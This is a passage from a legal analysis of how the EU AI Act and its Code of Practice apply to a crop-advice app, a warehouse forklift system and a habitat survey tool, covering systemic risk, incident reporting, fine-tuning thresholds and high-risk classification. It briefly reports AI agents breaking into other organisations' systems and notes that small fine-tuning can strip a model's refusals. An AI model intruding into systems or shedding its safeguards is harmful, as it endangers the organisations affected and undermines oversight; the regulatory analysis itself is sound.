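| Condition | Crop adviser | Warehouse system | Habitat survey tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific to the most advanced capabilities | No, small models also give wrong doses | Arguable, if only an advanced model could run the warehouse | Probably not, simpler image models also make such mistakes |
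| Significant impact on the EU market | No | No | No |
| Wide reach, or harm to health, safety, security, rights or society | Possibly, through drinking water | Yes, if harm to one worker's safety is enough | Doubtful |
| Can spread at scale | Only if the base model caused the error | Only if the base model caused the error | Only if the base model caused the error |

None of the three cases meets the market-impact condition, whether or not it meets the others. The provider of the warehouse system's model may well have duties under Article 55, since a leading commercial model probably exceeds the threshold. But that provider does not have to treat a single forklift accident as a systemic risk.

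### When many small harms share one cause

The result could change if the same defect caused the same harm in many places. Suppose a provider updates its model, and the new version sometimes confuses two units when converting herbicide doses. If 100,000 farms use the model through various apps, each asks 20 dose questions a season, and the error affects 0.5% of the answers, it produces 10,000 wrong doses, perhaps before anyone notices the pattern.

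Such a defect could well have a significant impact on the market, and it clearly spreads through the value chain. It is harder to say whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, since any model can confuse two units. A narrow reading excludes the case for that reason, while a broad reading includes it because only a very capable model would have been built into so many apps.

The Code gives the broad reading some support. The possible sources of systemic risk that Samwald and colleagues list include "lack of performance reliability", the number of businesses and people using the model, and the vulnerability of the ecological environment. They also expect providers to project current adoption rates forward when they look for risks. But they treat a model's reach as only a contributing characteristic, while the link to advanced capabilities is essential. Under the broad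 reading, almost any fault in a popular advanced model would have that link, so requiring it would exclude little.

The narrow reading therefore seems more likely to be right. A shared defect is most likely to qualify when the task needs an advanced model. For example, a defect might qualify if hundreds of warehouses let the same model plan their forklift traffic without human supervision, and one update made it misjudge crossings in all of them on the same day. The ability to control physical systems is on the Code's list of possible risk sources, and few simpler models could plan the traffic.

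The harms would also need to come from a common source in the model. If a hundred firms each introduce a different mistake when they fine-tune it, the total damage may be just as large, but no single risk has spread from the model through the chain.

### Compulsory and optional risks in the Code

A provider that signs the safety chapter of the Code must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
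- loss of human control over the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

None of these resembles a wrong herbicide dose, an ordinary forklift accident or a missed species.

The provider also has to list other risks that its model might pose and decide which of them are systemic. Samwald and colleagues give examples to draw on, including "risks of major accidents" and risks to critical sectors, "the environment, non-human welfare, economic security". A signatory therefore has to consider the environment, which goes beyond the wording of the Act's definition. If it concludes that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, it does not have to analyse the matter further.

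For the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable levels of risk based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. If it decides that environmental damage is a systemic risk, it may use other criteria where such levels are unsuitable. In either case, it may release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

The Code also requires a signatory to decide who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains this requirement and distinguishes between overseeing the risk, managing it, monitoring the work and checking that it is adequate. These are roles for boards, managers and auditors, and they do not divide responsibility between a model provider and a tool builder.

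### Downstream tools in the Code

The safety chapter covers only models, but Samwald and colleagues recognise that a model's effects depend on the system around it. The provider's risk assessment should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software into which others may build the model. The provider must test the model under conditions that match its expected use, with similar tools and connections. To do this, it has to consider the integrations it plans for the model and those it knows people already use with similar models.

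If a provider knows that logistics firms connect such models to forklifts, it should therefore test for systemic risks with that kind of connection, but it does not have to test any particular firm's software. It also has to tell the AI Office what it has assumed about how others will integrate the model, and revise its report if material changes in those integrations undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

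Much of this depends on what the provider knows. If the AI Office asks, the provider must describe how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". The provider of the warehouse system's model can at least see the logistics firm's requests, but the company that released the crop adviser's model may know nothing about the app.

The Code requires safeguards that can withstand attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks. The software firm that trains a model on agronomy data is not attacking it, but Fraser and colleagues showed that harmless training data can also weaken refusals. A safeguard that withstands deliberate attacks would probably withstand the agronomy data too. This protects against a farm app helping someone make a weapon, but it doesn't make the app's herbicide doses more accurate. The firm would take on the model provider's duties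 itself only after an unusually large modification.

### Reporting a single serious incident

Incident reporting comes closest of the Article 55 duties to covering the three cases, because it is not limited to systemic harms. The European Commission interprets "serious incident" as any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads to one of the events the Act lists for AI systems. These include death and serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment.

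Samwald and colleagues add deadlines for signatories, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The first report describes the harm and the events that led to it. A later report must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs.

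If a model with systemic risk seriously injures the worker by sending the forklift down the wrong aisle, the model's provider must report even this single accident. The lost habitat might also count as serious harm to the environment. If the crop adviser's downloaded model is below the systemic-risk level, the model's provider has no duty to report anything, however badly the herbicide damages the stream.

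Under the Code, the provider also has to find out about harms by searching media and police reports, social media and incident databases, and by telling tool builders and users how to report problems. A newspaper might report a forklift accident, but probably not a failed crop or a missed species.

The authorities may learn of even a major incident late. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

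A report to the AI Office does not compensate the injured worker, and under the Code it is not an admission of wrongdoing. It is useful for preventing further injuries, because the AI Office could notice that three warehouses have reported the same fault.

### How the Commission enforces the duties

The Commission can demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and order them to reduce a risk. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that in extreme cases the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

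The enforcement steps known so far are requests for information. The first requests went to more than 30 providers in August and covered two areas, safety on its own and copyright together with transparency, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

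The best-known requests followed cyber incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office questioned the two companies after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems and after the Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, even though unauthorised access to computer systems is much closer to the Code's compulsory risks than any risk in farming or ecology.

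Staff numbers will limit how much the AI Office can examine. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before enforcement powers took effect. Time is less of a constraint, since draft rules would give the Commission five years to impose a fine, and certain investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

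A tool builder that believes its model provider has broken these rules can complain to the AI Office, which has opened a reporting channel for this purpose. The complaint has to allege a breach of a duty, and a harmful answer alone is not a breach. If the logistics firm never received the information in Annex XII, it has grounds to complain. If the information was complete and the model still sent a forklift down the wrong aisle, the firm would have to show that the provider had breached another duty, for instance by leaving out a weakness it knew about.

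## When does fine-tuning make a company responsible for the model?

The firm behind the crop adviser changed a general-purpose model before selling it, so it might owe a model provider's duties as well as a system provider's. Recital 97 of the AI Act states that models may be fine-tuned into new models, but no article explains how large the change has to be. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission set a test for this that very few tool builders will meet.

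### The one-third test

According to the European Commission, a company that modifies another provider's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's practical indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission compares this approach with ordinary product law, under which an important change to a product's performance, purpose or type may turn it into a new product.

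The test applies only to companies other than the model's original provider. If the provider continues to train its own model, or has someone do so on its behalf, the result counts as the same model, however much compute is added. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the guidelines with the consultation draft, notes that the Commission made this explicit in the final text and kept the one-third threshold.

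If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original provider used and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead.

| What the modifier knows | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Neither, and the original model does not have systemic risk | One third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 |
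| Neither, and the original model has systemic risk | One third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 |

The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines at any time, but it does not seem to have done so. In May 2026, the download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two later dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these are probably mistakes because it describes the same 10^23 threshold as the 2025 text.

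### A worked example

For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Suppose the crop adviser's model has 8 billion parameters and its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens. The software firm then fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of agronomy text.

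- Original training: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Threshold, one third of that: 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP
- Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1 × 10^8) = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

The firm is below the threshold by a factor of 50,000.

Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, so it cancels out. To reach the threshold, the firm would have to train on a third as many tokens as the original provider did, or 5 trillion. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so the firm's 100 million tokens equal about 750 books of 100,000 words each. Five trillion tokens would fill more than 37 million such books, and there probably isn't that much writing about agronomy.

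Repeated training on the same text counts towards the threshold. In one of its examples, the Commission treats 61 billion tokens used 164 times as about 10 trillion tokens. But the firm would have to train on its agronomy data 50,000 times to reach the threshold, and the model would be useless long before then.

The result is similar for the habitat survey tool. If the ecological consultancy trains a model of the same size on 50,000 photographs of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP. In the warehouse case, the logistics firm uses no training compute because it does not change the model.

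The Commission made the threshold relative to the original compute so that it would treat small and large models equally. Training on a given amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so companies modifying large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data. But the relative threshold also depends on how much data the original provider used. If the provider had used 30 trillion tokens, the firm could have trained on almost 10 trillion without becoming a model provider, although its data and app would pose no less risk to farmers.

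### How knowing less can lower the threshold

Suppose a larger company trains the same model further, using 10^23 FLOP. If it knows how much compute the original training used, its threshold is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so it does not become a model provider. If it does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, its threshold is about seven times lower, at about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, so it does become one.

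The difference can be larger for the most advanced models. If a provider trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, a modifier that knows this may use up to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit for a modifier that does not know it. The fixed thresholds will rarely be higher, because they are based on an original model that only just reached the minimum for its class.

A cautious default gives modifiers a reason to ask for the original model's training compute, but it is unclear whether the provider has to give it. The minimum information the provider must give tool builders includes the number of parameters but not the training compute or the number of training tokens, and the modifier needs one of those two. Developers of open-weight models often publish both, so the problem mainly affects closed models. The missing information makes no difference to the crop adviser, because even the lower threshold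 would require almost 700 billion tokens of fine-tuning data.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Commission does not specify whether several modifications by the same company add up, and advises companies to keep a running total. The guidelines are no clearer about modifications by successive companies. If three firms modify a model one after another, each using 20% of the original compute, none reaches the threshold alone, but together they have used 60%.

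### Fine-tuning on the provider's servers

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. The customer uploads examples, and the provider runs the training and keeps the new weights (the model's parameters) on its own servers. This makes it unclear which of them has modified the model. The European Commission would decide case by case, and says control over the weights may be an important factor.

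If control over the weights determined who modifies a model, the original provider would count as the modifier. The new version would be part of the provider's existing model, and the one-third test would not apply. The provider might have to keep its documents up to date for thousands of versions trained on data its customers chose.

Such a rule would work fairly well for refusals, because a provider that hosts the training can check whether the training has weakened them. It would work less well for wrong herbicide doses, which the customer is better placed to notice. The software firm in the crop case can't use this argument, since it trained its own copy of the model on its own machines.

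### What a modifier owes above the threshold

A modifier that becomes a model provider does not have to document the whole model. The European Commission limits its basic duties to the modification:

- It documents what it changed, for the authorities and for companies that build on the modified model.
- It adopts a copyright policy for the data it used in the modification.
- It publishes a summary of that data.
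- If it is based outside the EU, it appoints a representative inside it.

If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The company that modified it must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. The guidelines do not expressly limit these duties to the modification. Applying them to the whole model would make sense, because a company can hardly assess how dangerous a model is by examining only the part it changed.

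Providers of some older models also have until August 2027 to comply. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, an article by compliance professionals, find it unclear what this means for a company that substantially modifies such a model in the meantime. The company may have to add to documents that do not exist yet.

Even if the software firm had these duties, they would do little to help the farmer. The firm would have to record that it used agronomy data, but it would not have to test the herbicide doses the model recommends. Some of the documents are meant for companies that build the modified model into a product, and in the crop case that company is the firm itself. A lower threshold would therefore give the authorities more information about specialised models but would not directly make the models' advice more accurate.

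### Can the original provider foresee smaller changes?

The European Commission justifies its threshold by arguing that a modification that large probably changes the model enough for authorities and tool builders to need new information, and probably involves enough data to raise copyright questions. For original models with systemic risk, it adds that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how the modification will change that risk.

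The argument about foresight justifies the threshold only if the original provider can foresee the effects of modifications below it. Guo and colleagues weakened the 8-billion-parameter model's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples. If each example had 500 tokens, training on them once would take 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, about one hundred-millionth of the threshold. A provider that has released its model for download may never learn of such a modification.

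The provider can still prepare for weakened refusals without knowing who will weaken them. It can remove the refusals from a copy of its model and test what the copy can do. This gives a rough idea of how dangerous the model could become after a little training by another company. It is harder to predict what a model will learn from trillions of new tokens, so the Commission's distinction is reasonable for systemic risk. The distinction is imperfect because a small, carefully chosen dataset on a dangerous subject could also give a model knowledge that its provider had deliberately left out.

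The distinction doesn't work for ordinary harm in one sector. The provider of the crop adviser's model can foresee that some firm will fine-tune it badly, but not that one firm's data contains an outdated dose for one herbicide. It could not foresee this any better if the firm had used a thousand times less data. The Commission's argument, however, concerns systemic risk, and a wrong dose on one farm is not a systemic risk, whether or not the fine-tuning crosses the threshold.

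### Certainty for small firms

The European Commission defends the high threshold mainly on practical grounds. In its answers to companies, it says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances", so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without excessive burdens. It also says the guidelines provide legal certainty.

The compute threshold does give small firms certainty. Endal and colleagues object that tool builders may find compute hard to measure, especially without information from the original provider. That matters to a company near the threshold, but a firm 50,000 times below it needs only a very rough estimate. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

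A high threshold usually spares companies only a modest amount of work. Endal and colleagues consider the basic duties manageable, since they cover only the modification and companies usually need most of the same documents for other purposes. A firm that fine-tunes for a living should know what data it used anyway. The threshold matters much more to a small firm that fine-tunes one of the most advanced models, because without a high one the firm might have to carry out the same kind of risk assessment as the company that trained the model.

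A firm below the threshold still has the duties of a system provider. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, another law firm's guide, gives the example of a company that modestly fine-tunes a model for a customer chatbot and sells it under its own brand. The company is only a system provider, and the original provider keeps the model duties. How well this protects the public depends on the duties that apply to the system, which are light for many chatbots.

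### Compute as a measure of change

Critics of the threshold argue that compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Endal and colleagues point out that some modifications need little compute but greatly affect a model's behaviour and risks, and that participants in the Commission's consultation had raised this problem. The Commission partly agrees, calling training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

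The compute threshold can be wrong in both directions. Someone can remove a model's refusals with very little compute, while a company might use a great deal training on text much like the original data and end up with almost the same model. The first error seems far more common, because fine-tuning is cheap and very few companies can afford to repeat a third of a large model's training.

In theory, the European Commission can correct such errors, because the one-third figure is only an indicator and the test is whether the change is significant. A regulator could argue that a firm that used 100 examples to remove a model's refusals had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But in its published answers, the Commission says that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the figure, which comes close to treating it as the whole test. A small firm could reasonably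 rely on that, and it would be surprising if the Commission penalised one.

The law firm CMS nevertheless advises companies to record why their modifications do not meet the test. Endal and colleagues describe two approaches. A conservative company documents every adaptation as if the duties might apply. A pragmatic one accepts the duties only if it has clearly changed the model's behaviour, generality or risks, or exceeded the compute threshold. The pragmatic approach saves work, but the company may need a stronger justification if an authority challenges it.

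One of their real cases resembles the warehouse system. An IT company sold a platform of chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to which it had added its own prompts and retrieval from customers' documents. It was unsure whether selling the chatbots under its own brand made it a model provider. It concluded that it was not, because it had hardly changed the model, but decided to keep technical documentation anyway. The logistics firm could reach the same conclusion about its forklift software, even if its prompts made the forklifts dangerous.

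The AI Office also has to rely largely on companies' own figures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that three civil society groups have asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to check providers' claims about matters such as compute use. The groups are concerned with the most advanced models. A modifier that has never identified itself as a provider would be even harder to check.

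### What the original provider still owes

If the software firm does not become a model provider, someone else may have to document its changes, but the Commission does not say who. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make. The Act does not oblige the software firm to report its changes to the original provider, so Orrick advises commercial providers to require such reports by contract.

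This reading probably puts too much of a burden on the original provider. The guidelines distinguish other companies' modifications from the provider's own development of its model. The provider must therefore keep the description of its own model accurate, but it is hard to see why it should also describe a farm app it has never heard of. If it doesn't have to, nobody has a model-level duty to document the firm's changes. Orrick warns that such a gap could frustrate the Act's transparency aims.

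The original provider has few remaining duties in the case of the crop adviser. If the open-source exemption applies, the provider still owes a copyright policy, a training summary and usage information, but these do not have to cover the agronomy data. If the model has systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing that risk, including the foreseeable effects of fine-tuning.

The Commission says that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. Orrick nonetheless suggests an exception for a modifier that places the modified model on the market under its own name. It bases this on the EU's general guide to product rules, which the Commission cites. But if a new name were enough, many firms that sell fine-tuned models would be model providers, and the requirement of a significant change would have little purpose.

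The provider of an open-source model can't easily solve the problem through its licence. If the licence required users to report every modification, the provider might lose the open-source exemption, because the Commission accepts only a few conditions, such as crediting the author or passing the model on under the same terms. Orrick notes that the Commission has not defined which safety restrictions it would accept.

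### Tests based on behaviour or risk

The most direct alternative is to compare the model before and after the change. A regulator could set standard tests and treat the modifier as a provider if the results differed by more than a certain amount. The European Commission says it may in future use benchmarks in a similar way, to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

Such a test would detect the loss of refusals that a compute threshold misses, but it would be less predictable. Fraser and colleagues trained two models in the same way, and chance alone produced a gap of nine percentage points in their compliance with unsafe instructions. Chance could therefore decide whether a firm became a model provider. A fair test would need several training runs and an agreed way of scoring answers, which would be expensive for a small firm. It would also miss wrong herbicide doses unless it included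 questions about herbicides.

Under a test of generality, a firm could escape the model rules more easily the more it specialised its model. Suppose fine-tuning left the crop adviser's model able to answer only farm questions. This would be a significant change in generality, but the model would no longer be general-purpose, so the firm could not be the provider of a general-purpose model.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining the compute threshold with what they call consequence scanning, in which the modifier looks for risks that its change has introduced or made worse. They borrow an engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, which ranks possible failures by how severe, frequent and hard to detect they are. A wrong herbicide dose would rank high because it can destroy a crop and the farmer may not notice it until after spraying. The software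 firm could then count as a provider even though it used very little compute.

Hacker and Holweg would also have the original provider test the base model in general conditions and the modifier test its version in the setting where people will use it. Comparing the two versions can show where a fault began. If the unmodified model recommends the right dose and the fine-tuned one does not, the modifier probably caused the error. They would scale the duties to the extent of the modification and the possible harm, and give small firms simpler ways to comply.

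Their proposal fits the harms in the three cases better because it starts from what could go wrong. But it gives up some of the certainty that makes the one-third test attractive, since two firms that make the same change could in good faith reach different conclusions about its risks. A careful firm might find more risks than a careless one and so take on more duties. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring every company that sells a modified model to do the scan, whether or not it then counts as the model's provider.

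## Which farming, logistics and ecological tools count as high-risk in the EU?

A system provider's duties depend mainly on whether its tool is high-risk. For a high-risk system, the AI Act requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, logs, clear instructions, human oversight, and adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The accuracy requirement could have helped the farmer who sprayed the wrong dose. For most other systems, the Act requires little beyond supporting the provider's staff in understanding AI and, if the tool is a chatbot, making clear to users that it is a machine.

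Article 6 contains two routes to high-risk status. The product route covers AI in products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. The listed-use route covers particular uses that Annex III lists in eight areas. Neither farming nor nature conservation is one of those areas. Logistics tools fall under this route mainly through two of them, employment and critical infrastructure.

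Under both routes, classification depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Providers therefore have considerable influence over how their tools are classified, though a vague or misleading description can count against them.

The most detailed interpretation of Article 6 is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in three parts on 19 May, after the Act's deadline of 2 February. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from a compliance software company, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. A final version would not bind the courts,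 but national authorities are likely to use it as a starting point.

### What counts as a safety component

A system is high-risk under the product route only if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law regulating that product requires an outside body to assess the product before sale.

The Digital Omnibus on AI amended the definition of a safety component in July. A component qualifies in either of two ways:

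- It fulfils a safety function, which now means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

A camera that stops a robot when someone steps into its work area qualifies in the first way. The second way covers components that have no safety function but create a danger if they fail.

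According to Recital 7 of the Digital Omnibus, the old definition was too unclear and could have made more systems high-risk than the risks justified. The recital states that a system has no safety function if it is meant only for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. A new paragraph in Article 6 makes this a rule, and another adds an exception for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

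A manufacturer therefore can't avoid the high-risk rules just by calling its software an optimiser. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The AI is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. AI that only plans when to heat the house is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold or raise the bill. The failure has to be more than a theoretical possibility, but it can include a wrong output, a delay or a gradual loss of accuracy.

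### The Commission's farming examples

The European Commission says AI that chooses where to spray chemicals on a field may be a safety component, even if its purpose is to save chemicals, because it could endanger nearby people if it fails to account for them. AI in a drone or farm robot that forecasts yields or optimises irrigation is not a safety component, because in the Commission's view its failure would not endanger health, safety or property.

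That is convincing for yield forecasts. A farmer who relies on a bad forecast may hire too many pickers or sell the harvest too cheaply, and the Commission does not treat purely financial loss as endangerment.

The reasoning is less convincing for irrigation. If the software leaves the pumps off during a heatwave, an orchard can die, and the Commission itself counts loss of property as harm. Under a footnote, such a system may still qualify if its failure could endanger people or property, so an irrigation firm can learn little about its own product from the example.

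The July amendments make the irrigation case harder. The definition of a safety component mentions both persons and property, but the rule excluding optimisers has a new exception for dangerous ones that mentions only health and safety. Suppose a fault in the irrigation software could kill the orchard but not hurt anyone. The software seems to meet the definition, but the rule on optimisers seems to exclude it, and the exception may not bring it back. Recital 7 refers to property as well as persons, so the legislators probably did not mean to drop property. But a manufacturer could still use the difference in wording to argue that its software is exempt.

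### Which products need an outside assessment

Whether the second condition is met depends on the product. A new type of tractor needs approval from a national authority, but most manufacturers of machinery assess their own products. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) lists categories that need more scrutiny, including certain saws and presses, and safety systems that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The list does not include ordinary forklifts or sprayers as such.

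It is unclear whether a model counts as having self-evolving behaviour if it stops learning before the manufacturer sells it. If such a model does not, many AI safety systems now on sale could fall outside that category.

For some categories of machinery, the manufacturer may assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. The European Commission considers that such machinery still meets the second condition, which concerns third-party assessment, even if no third party assesses it. In its view, the condition depends on how much scrutiny the law attaches to the product, and a manufacturer should not be able to change its product's risk class by choosing a different procedure. The Digital Omnibus confirms that manufacturers with the option to assess their own products keep it when those products contain high-risk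 AI.

Under another new paragraph in Article 6, a product does not meet the condition if it needs the outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### Software that manages warehouse staff

The listed employment uses include some tools for managing existing workers. A tool is high-risk if its intended purpose is to make decisions affecting the terms of their work, their promotion or their dismissal, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate their performance and behaviour.

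The European Commission gives several examples that resemble warehouse software.

| Tool | Draft classification | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Shift scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, refused shifts and ratings | High-risk | Evaluates behaviour and affects pay and access to work |
| Tool that assigns tasks by availability, distance or possession of a forklift permit | Not high-risk | Uses neutral criteria tied to the job |
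| Parcel tracker that alerts only the employee in charge to labelling or routing mistakes | Not high-risk | Helps with the work and does not assess the worker |
| Monthly report compiled from attendance data that staff entered themselves | Listed use, but exempt | Only prepares information for a manager |

The law's wording is "monitor and evaluate", but the Commission considers either one enough to put a tool in this category. Software that rates warehouse workers on how many items they pick per hour would therefore be high-risk even if the rating never affected their pay.

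Systems used purely for safety are outside the category. A camera that warns a forklift driver about a pedestrian does not become high-risk just because it monitors the driver. If the employer also used the warnings in the driver's annual appraisal, the exemption would no longer apply.

These rules mainly protect workers from unfair treatment, and the classification takes almost no account of the risk of physical injury. A tool that gives the slowest pickers the worst shifts falls into this high-risk category even if it never causes an accident. Assigning tasks by location and forklift permit does not put a tool in the category, even if those assignments repeatedly put workers at risk of being hit by a forklift.

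### When a listed use is exempt

Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them.
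- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the relevant rules.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the exemption narrowly, because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. A tool that sorts files by date can qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably can't.

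A system that profiles people cannot be exempt. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their performance at work, so most tools that rank staff don't qualify for an exemption. Having a manager approve every shift plan doesn't exempt a system either, because human involvement doesn't change what the system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway.

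A provider also cannot avoid high-risk classification by splitting its product. If one module organises data about workers and another uses the result to assign shifts, the Commission would assess them together. It applies the same principle to linked AI agents that jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

The exemption covers only listed uses. A safety component in a regulated product can't benefit from it, however narrow its task.

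### Water supply and road traffic

Critical infrastructure is another of the eight areas. AI is high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission interprets this more strictly than the product rules. The system must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity and be meant for an operator that a member state has officially designated as critical.

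Most farms fall outside this category. Water supply here means drinking water and waste water, so software that irrigates fields from a farm's own well is not included. The category covers AI pressure sensors in drinking-water networks and systems that predict sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

The category also covers few logistics tools. An AI system that detects heavy objects on weak bridges is high-risk when a designated road authority uses it, but a haulier's route planner that sends a heavy lorry over such a bridge is not, because the haulier does not manage road traffic. This is a strange result if the aim is to keep lorries off weak bridges, though the Commission probably interprets the law correctly.

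Member states may keep the list of critical operators confidential, so a provider may not know whether a customer is on it. The European Commission suggests that the provider can meet the high-risk requirements anyway, or that the customer can require compliance in its contract without saying why. Both options are workable, but the first could make a small firm that sells pump-monitoring software to 50 water companies pay for compliance that none of them legally needs.

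Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It excludes tools that only provide support or information, including software that analyses traffic flow, but includes a real-time translation tool for transport staff because clear communication contributes to safety. It also counts detecting worn parts as a safety function if neglecting them could directly cause harm, but excludes predictive maintenance on roads when it is only one of several safeguards. Some cases therefore seem to depend on whether there is a backup, and a provider may not know what backup its customers have.

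### Tractors and machinery under their own laws

Even when a product contains high-risk AI, the AI Act may barely apply, depending on which of Annex I's two sections covers the product. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the high-risk requirements apply directly alongside the product's own safety law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, including the classification rule and amendments to other laws, so the detailed requirements have to come from the law for that product.

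Agricultural and forestry vehicles, which Regulation (EU) No 167/2013 covers, were in Section B from the start. When the Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components in tractors, it has to take the AI Act's main requirements into account. It has no deadline for writing these rules, and "take into account" leaves it considerable freedom.

The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026, but gave the Commission firmer instructions than it has for tractors. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the relevant parts of the following provisions.

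| Provision of the AI Act | Subject |
|---|---|
| Chapter III, Section 2 | Risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Article 17 | The provider's system for managing quality |
| Article 19 | Keeping the logs that the system generates |
| Article 72 | Monitoring the system after sale |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents |

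The list omits Article 25, which deals with what suppliers and tool builders owe each other, and Article 26, which sets out the duties of deployers such as warehouse operators. A forklift manufacturer that builds a language model into its controls may therefore be unable to rely on Article 25 against the model's supplier. The supplier still has duties as a model provider, because Section B limits only the rules for AI systems.

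### Arguments about moving machinery

Machinery manufacturers have a reasonable case for the change. They already assess the dangers of a moving forklift, including its braking distance and the visibility from its cab, and faulty AI is another reason a forklift might hit someone. Under a single law, they can do one assessment for one set of inspectors. Recital 42 of the Digital Omnibus similarly cites overlaps between the two laws and the special nature of the sector. Small manufacturers probably gain most, since they have the fewest staff to work through two sets of rules.

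The EU arguably had less drastic ways to remove the overlap. The European Commission points out that manufacturers could already add AI risks to their existing systems for managing risk and quality. The Digital Omnibus also lets the Commission exempt products that stay in Section A from individual AI Act requirements where the product's own law protects people at least as well. The Commission could have done this for machinery, and any requirement without an equivalent would have continued to apply.

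The change also depends on the Commission meeting its deadline. If it adopts the new machinery requirements late, the AI Act's requirements do not apply in the meantime, and manufacturers have only the general machinery rules to follow. Delays have been common in this field. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the high-risk standards and that only one standard, on quality management, had come out. Machinery manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until they have their own, but a single standard gives them little guidance.

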